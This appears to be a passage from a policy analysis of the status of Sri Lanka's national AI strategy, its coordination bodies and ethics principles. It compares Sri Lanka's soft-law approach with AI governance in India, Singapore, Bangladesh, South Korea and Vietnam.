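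### Has the strategy become official?

In December 2025 Chandana named three priorities: an official national strategy as soon as possible, a coordination committee whose members have time for the work, and a short set of principles for AI ethics and governance.

Accounts of the strategy's status conflict. Weerasinghe reported in *New National Artificial Intelligence Strategy aligns with national and international best practices* (September 2024) that the government had launched it that week. According to AB magazine's *Sri Lanka's AI adoption challenge*, the government unveiled it in 2025. A columnist wrote in the Daily FT's *Time for AI to make inroads in Sri Lanka* (2026) that the Cabinet had approved it in August 2024, and asked why it had produced so little.

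The columnist was right about the Cabinet, which approved President Wickremesinghe's proposal "to implement the national strategy on artificial intelligence in Sri Lanka", according to the Cabinet of Ministers' *Cabinet Decisions taken at the Cabinet Meeting conducted on 26-08-2024* (2024). Yet twelve days later the Ministry of Technology published the strategy as a draft for consultation, and the committee's chair wrote in the foreword that the consultation would refine it before the government adopted it. Perhaps the Cabinet approved the programme and left the wording open. The English version of the decision doesn't mention a consultation, but it is a translation, and the Sinhala text prevails if they differ.

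Under President Dissanayake, officials have treated the strategy as unfinished. In June 2025 the Information and Communication Technology Agency (ICTA), the state's digital agency, listed the "formulation" of a national AI and data strategy as work to be done. Biometric Update's *Sri Lanka emphasizes AI for digital economy growth* quotes Hans Wijayasuriya, the president's adviser on the digital economy, as saying that a draft national AI policy was being prepared. It isn't clear whether the "policy" and the "strategy" are the same document. In December 2025 Chandana said the government had yet to release an updated version, and in May 2026 Natesan still called the strategy a draft.

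The ministry's annual report leaves the status of the AI strategy unclear. Officials wrote that Sri Lanka "has introduced" an AI strategy and described the five foundations of the 2024 draft. They wrote that the Cabinet approved the separate digital economy strategy in March 2024, but gave no approval date for the AI strategy.

The previous Cabinet approved implementing a strategy that was still a draft. There is no public record up to early December 2026 of the present government adopting a final version, and it is unclear whether it still relies on the 2024 decision. Chandana's first priority therefore remains unmet, a year after he said he expected an updated strategy to become official policy "in the near future".

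Chandana wanted the strategy to have official status partly because the state could then reallocate budgets and set up bodies to carry it out. The ministry had already planned to spend 750 million rupees on a "National AI Drive" in 2025, a quarter of the extra money it received that year. The government can evidently fund AI without an official strategy, but it lacks published aims against which parliament or the public could judge the spending.

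### Coordination and principles

The government has done more about coordination, though mostly by announcing new institutions. ICTA's *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech* (2025) said that ICTA would dissolve its AI Advisory Committee and run the work itself, under board-level programme leaders. The work would later move to GovTech, a state-owned company that carries out digital projects, and to a Digital Economy Authority, which would set policy. ICTA said the work needed executive leadership and institutional capacity, which resembles Chandana's complaint about volunteers. Six months later he was still calling for a coordination committee, so he evidently didn't think the change had been enough.

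The Authority still needs a law, and the Cabinet told the government's legal draftsman to prepare a Digital Economy Bill only in June 2026, a year after ICTA's announcement. According to the Daily FT's *Cabinet directs Legal Draftsman to prepare Digital Economy Bill* (2026), the bill would create an institutional framework with legal powers, attract skilled people and support the development of AI. Xinhua's *Sri Lanka to draft digital economy bill to support digital transformation* (2026) adds that the framework would cover regulation and enforcement as well as policy. If parliament passes the bill, Sri Lanka could have a full-time body of the kind Chandana wants, although he would have preferred one that didn't have to wait for legislation.

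The government also plans a National AI Institute, which was still in development in July 2026. The Daily FT's *SLT-Mobitel champions National AI Institute to power Sri Lanka’s AI future* (2026) describes it as a platform for government, universities, industry and foreign partners. It is meant to coordinate existing AI work and host discussions on governance, a role similar to that of Chandana's council. Its first announced partners include the telecoms group SLT-Mobitel, which will supply infrastructure. That could give researchers useful computing power, but a company that sells AI services shouldn't have much say over the rules for government AI.

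Weeraratne mentioned the institute again when he launched Sri Lanka AI Week, but still as a plan. The Ministry of Digital Economy's *Sri Lanka AI Week 2026 Officially Announced to Accelerate National Digital Transformation* (2026) lists a conference, a technology exhibition and an awards ceremony as the main events. The week took place in late September. It may have raised interest in AI and helped local firms find customers, but the announced programme included nothing equivalent to a coordination committee.

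Principles should have been the easiest of the three to deliver. Chandana said the document needn't be long or start from scratch, and the draft already contains suitable material. Some of its seven core principles are really economic aims, such as a focus on adoption, but its list of ethical considerations covers fairness, safety, privacy, explainability, and people's ability to contest harmful decisions. The government could have adopted that list separately while it worked on the rest.

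As far as the public record shows, Sri Lanka hasn't yet published national guidelines for public-sector AI. The closest equivalent is an AI policy framework for state universities. The University Grants Commission led the work with the US embassy, and Prime Minister Harini Amarasuriya attended the launch in May 2026, according to Ada Derana's *Sri Lanka must shape AI future through ethics, policy and inclusive governance* (2026). Other sectors might use the framework as a model, but it wouldn't cover a welfare office's duties to applicants.

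## Comparison with India, Singapore and other Asian countries

Munasinghe asked Chandana which countries Sri Lanka could learn from if it doesn't want an EU-style law. Chandana said that regulatory models "cannot be transplanted wholesale" because state capacity matters, then discussed India and Singapore.

India and Singapore rely mainly on guidance and existing laws, as Chandana wants Sri Lanka to do. But both governments are much more capable than Sri Lanka's and may have chosen guidance simply because they prefer it, so their choices are weak evidence about what a government with few specialists should do.

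### India

Chandana said that India considered a dedicated AI law and then shifted to governance guidelines. He said the guidelines rely on strong data protection legislation and an AI Safety Institute that coordinates activity, while industry bodies write their own ethical principles.

The government's press office, PIB, describes the current approach in much the same way. According to its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the drafting committee reviewed existing law and concluded that it could deal with many AI risks. Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation* reports that S. Krishnan, the top official at the IT ministry, said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation "at this stage". The earlier plan for a law is harder to confirm, and Chandana gave no details of it. A news report carried by LexisNexis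 (2025) says only that the November 2025 guidelines heavily revised a framework from that January.

Some of what he described was also not yet in place. Mohanty's *AI Governance in South Asia* (February 2026) says the Safety Institute was not yet operational. India had issued the rules implementing its data protection act only a month before Chandana's interview, and they take effect in stages. It was therefore relying partly on a law not yet fully in force, which is closer to Sri Lanka's position than the word "strong" suggests. India did have active sector regulators. The Reserve Bank of India has a framework for AI in finance, and the medical research council has guidelines for health care. Chandana suggested similar guidance for Sri Lankan hospitals, written jointly by the country's AI authority and medical experts.

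India's programme also includes binding rules, introduced in 2026, that set faster deadlines for platforms to take down harmful AI-generated content. The committee's action plan begins with a study of legal gaps, moves on to amending laws and piloting sandboxes, and ends with new laws for emerging risks. The Sri Lankan draft follows roughly the same order, but India added a binding rule on deepfakes within months because the harm was already clear. The deepfake rule is probably the best example of how Chandana's phased approach is supposed to work. PIB also concedes that voluntary frameworks lack legal force and that users often have no effective way to complain, and the committee wanted to make complaint procedures mandatory.

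Chandana thinks India's stronger central state limits the comparison. India gave its national AI mission about $1.2 billion, or roughly 17 US cents per person per year if spread over five years. Sri Lanka allocated about $5 million for 2024, or 23 cents per person, so funding per person doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. But a safety institute needs about as many experts to serve 22 million people as 1.4 billion, so a small country has to pay far more per person for the same institution. Chandana's emphasis on talent therefore seems right.

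### Singapore

Chandana's description of Singapore is accurate on the main points. Manoj Harjani writes in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), edited by Nachiappan, that Singapore has avoided a general AI law in favour of voluntary frameworks. It launched its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, updated it in 2020, and added AI Verify in 2022. The data protection commission and the media regulator published the update jointly, which fits Chandana's remark about the commission's expertise.

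AI Verify combines software tests of a model with a checklist on how an organisation manages it. A Sri Lankan hospital could use tests like these to check whether a tuberculosis-screening model misses more cases in women than in men. The software is free, but the hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for a sample of patients and someone who could interpret the results. The hospital could also ignore a bad result, but the health ministry could change that without a new law by refusing to buy tools that hadn't passed the tests.

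Besides adapting AI Verify, the committee behind the draft strategy wanted to pilot a regulatory sandbox. Chandana thinks sandboxes let firms experiment without immediate fear of breaking the law and help officials learn about the risks. Relief from the PDPA would help firms little at present because its duties and penalties aren't yet in force, though banks and hospitals have other rules to worry about. Officials could still learn from a sandbox if someone had time to supervise it.

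Singapore ranked 7th of 195 countries in the 2025 Oxford Insights readiness index, while Sri Lanka ranked 85th the year before. Harjani attributes Singapore's position to strengths built over decades, including close coordination between the state and industry, and to a research budget of S$37 billion across all fields for 2026 to 2030. He also points out that success in limiting AI's social risks is harder to define than competitiveness. A high ranking is therefore poor evidence that voluntary rules protect people. Singapore is a good source of free tools for Sri Lanka, but the two countries differ too much in capacity for Singapore's experience to show whether Sri Lankan firms and ministries would follow voluntary rules.

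Elsewhere in Nachiappan's collection, Jose Miguelito Enriquez gives a reason for soft law that is closer to Chandana's. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose eleven members have very uneven resources and don't include Sri Lanka, publishes voluntary guides partly because binding rules may fail in practice if nobody has dealt with enforcement capacity first. Enriquez accepts the drawback that governments can put their own AI ambitions ahead of regional goals that nobody enforces.

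### Five countries without an AI law

Mohanty's study, published by the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, covers India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan. In February 2026, none of the five had a separate AI law or an immediate plan for one. They were adapting existing laws and using guidance, an approach Mohanty calls pragmatic.

Chandana reviewed a draft of the study and commented on it, so it isn't independent support for his view. Another reviewer, Balaraman Ravindran, heads the centre and also led the committee that wrote India's guidelines. The absence of AI laws is easy enough to check. Whether it reflects a shared and sensible policy is more a matter of interpretation, and the laws beneath the guidance vary a good deal:

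| Country | Main law protecting personal data | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | Rules issued; taking effect in stages |
| Sri Lanka | PDPA 2022 | Regulator established; duties and rights not in force |
| Bangladesh | Personal Data Protection Ordinance 2025 | Approved by the cabinet; implementation unfinished |
| Nepal | Individual Privacy Act 2018 | In force, but silent on automated decisions |
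| Bhutan | Information, Communications and Media Act 2018 | General communications law; data governance framework planned |

The study itself describes Sri Lanka's PDPA simply as "in force".

Nepal should worry supporters of a gradual approach. Mohanty found that its private sector operates without legislation on liability for AI. Nepali software exporters follow European and American privacy rules because their foreign clients require it, but the domestic market is unregulated. Nepal lacks both an AI law and much of what Chandana would use in place of one. Mohanty's study shows that his approach is normal in South Asia, but it barely addresses whether people harmed by AI in these countries get any redress.

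### Bangladesh's seven bodies

The governments of Bangladesh, South Korea and Vietnam have each drafted or passed the sort of detailed rules Chandana thinks Sri Lanka should avoid for now. This makes the countries useful comparisons, though he didn't discuss them in the interview.

Bangladesh's interim government published a draft AI policy for 2026 to 2030 in late January 2026, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026). Mohanty had used a 2024 draft. Hasan reports in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* that the new draft would prohibit social scoring and indiscriminate biometric surveillance. It would require impact assessments for high-risk uses such as credit and health care, and would make whoever deploys a high-risk system liable for harm regardless of intent. Parliament would create an independent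 committee to audit systems and recommend suspending harmful ones. An AI Act would replace the policy in 2030, so even Bangladesh planned to work in phases, though with many more controls in the first.

Chowdhury and Das, former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, count seven regulatory bodies in the draft (*Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, 2026). They write that new regulators in Bangladesh start with officials on loan from other ministries. They expect the proposed data authority to open with about a dozen officials, most of whom would know nothing about machine learning. Major government databases can't yet exchange records.

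This is Chandana's argument about capacity, made by people who have worked in a bureaucracy with similar problems, and it supports him more directly than India or Singapore does. But it is a prediction, because the draft hadn't taken effect when they wrote. By July 2026 a new government was still formulating a national AI policy, according to BSS's *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (2026), so Bangladesh doesn't yet offer an example of an AI regulator failing. Wasif (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, was more favourable and saw the draft as a genuine attempt to build oversight before AI spreads too far, although he too thought its success would depend on implementation.

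The article's other examples fit Chandana's argument less well. Despite the article's title, several concern strategies and policies, much like Sri Lanka's draft. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an AI ethics council that still doesn't exist. Rwanda estimated that its AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million by 2023. A government that can't staff a regulator may not be able to staff an advisory council either, so choosing soft law doesn't avoid this problem for Sri Lanka.

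Chowdhury and Das don't think developing countries should wait. Their recommendations to train civil servants before agencies deploy AI and to focus on two or three sectors fit Chandana's advice. They also want government databases that can share data, and one well-funded regulator "with real authority", with more power than Chandana's non-statutory council would have. They warn that a framework nobody can enforce misleads citizens about how well the state protects them, a warning that could also apply to the PDPA as Chandana describes it.

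### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies must tell users in advance when a service uses generative or "high-impact" AI. Operators of high-impact systems must also manage risks, explain results and provide human oversight.

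South Korea's government will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, and an industry association runs a help desk for companies. The government also has a national committee chaired by the president, an AI policy centre and a safety research institute, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026).

Even so, companies have had trouble working out what the act requires. Six months after it took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported industry concerns about the test for high-impact AI. Kim's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reported that in November a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, was still complaining that it was unclear who owed which duties. Kang also thought the procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims were inadequate for accidents caused by AI systems acting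 on their own.

If South Korea finds these categories hard to apply, Sri Lanka would presumably find them harder, which supports Chandana's argument. But the Korean act also suggests an option he didn't discuss, which is to impose a duty now and delay the fines, so that organisations know what the law requires while the regulator learns. Sri Lanka, by contrast, delayed the PDPA's duties as well as its penalties. A short law requiring agencies to disclose their use of AI and hear appeals would be much less work for a regulator than the Korean act. But South Korea is richer and better staffed, so its experience can't settle whether Sri Lanka could enforce even a short law.

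Vietnam may be a better test of Chandana's argument from capacity because its average income is close to Sri Lanka's. Its National Assembly passed a dedicated AI law in December 2025, due to take effect in March 2026. This suggests that a country need not be rich to legislate on AI, but enforcing a law is harder than passing one, and it is too early to judge enforcement. If Vietnamese regulators are handling complaints competently in a few years, Chandana's argument will look much weaker.

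### The Asia AI4D Observatory

LIRNEasia can now gather some of the missing evidence. Since February 2026 it has co-led the Asia AI4D Observatory, a three-year project on responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry. Perera (2026), in *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development*, lists the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia as the other co-leads.

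The partners plan to benchmark countries' progress continuously and to map six things AI depends on, including data, computing power, skills and regulation. They will also build a regional collection of responsible uses of AI and a framework for evaluating them. By July 2026 LIRNEasia had begun the mapping and was studying existing AI indices to find gaps. Training and work with governments come mostly in the second and third years.

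How useful this is for the argument about soft law will depend on what the partners measure. A benchmark that counted policies and proposed institutions would have made Bangladesh's draft look better than it was. It would be more informative to record how many people in each country challenged an automated decision, how long they waited and how often an official changed the result.
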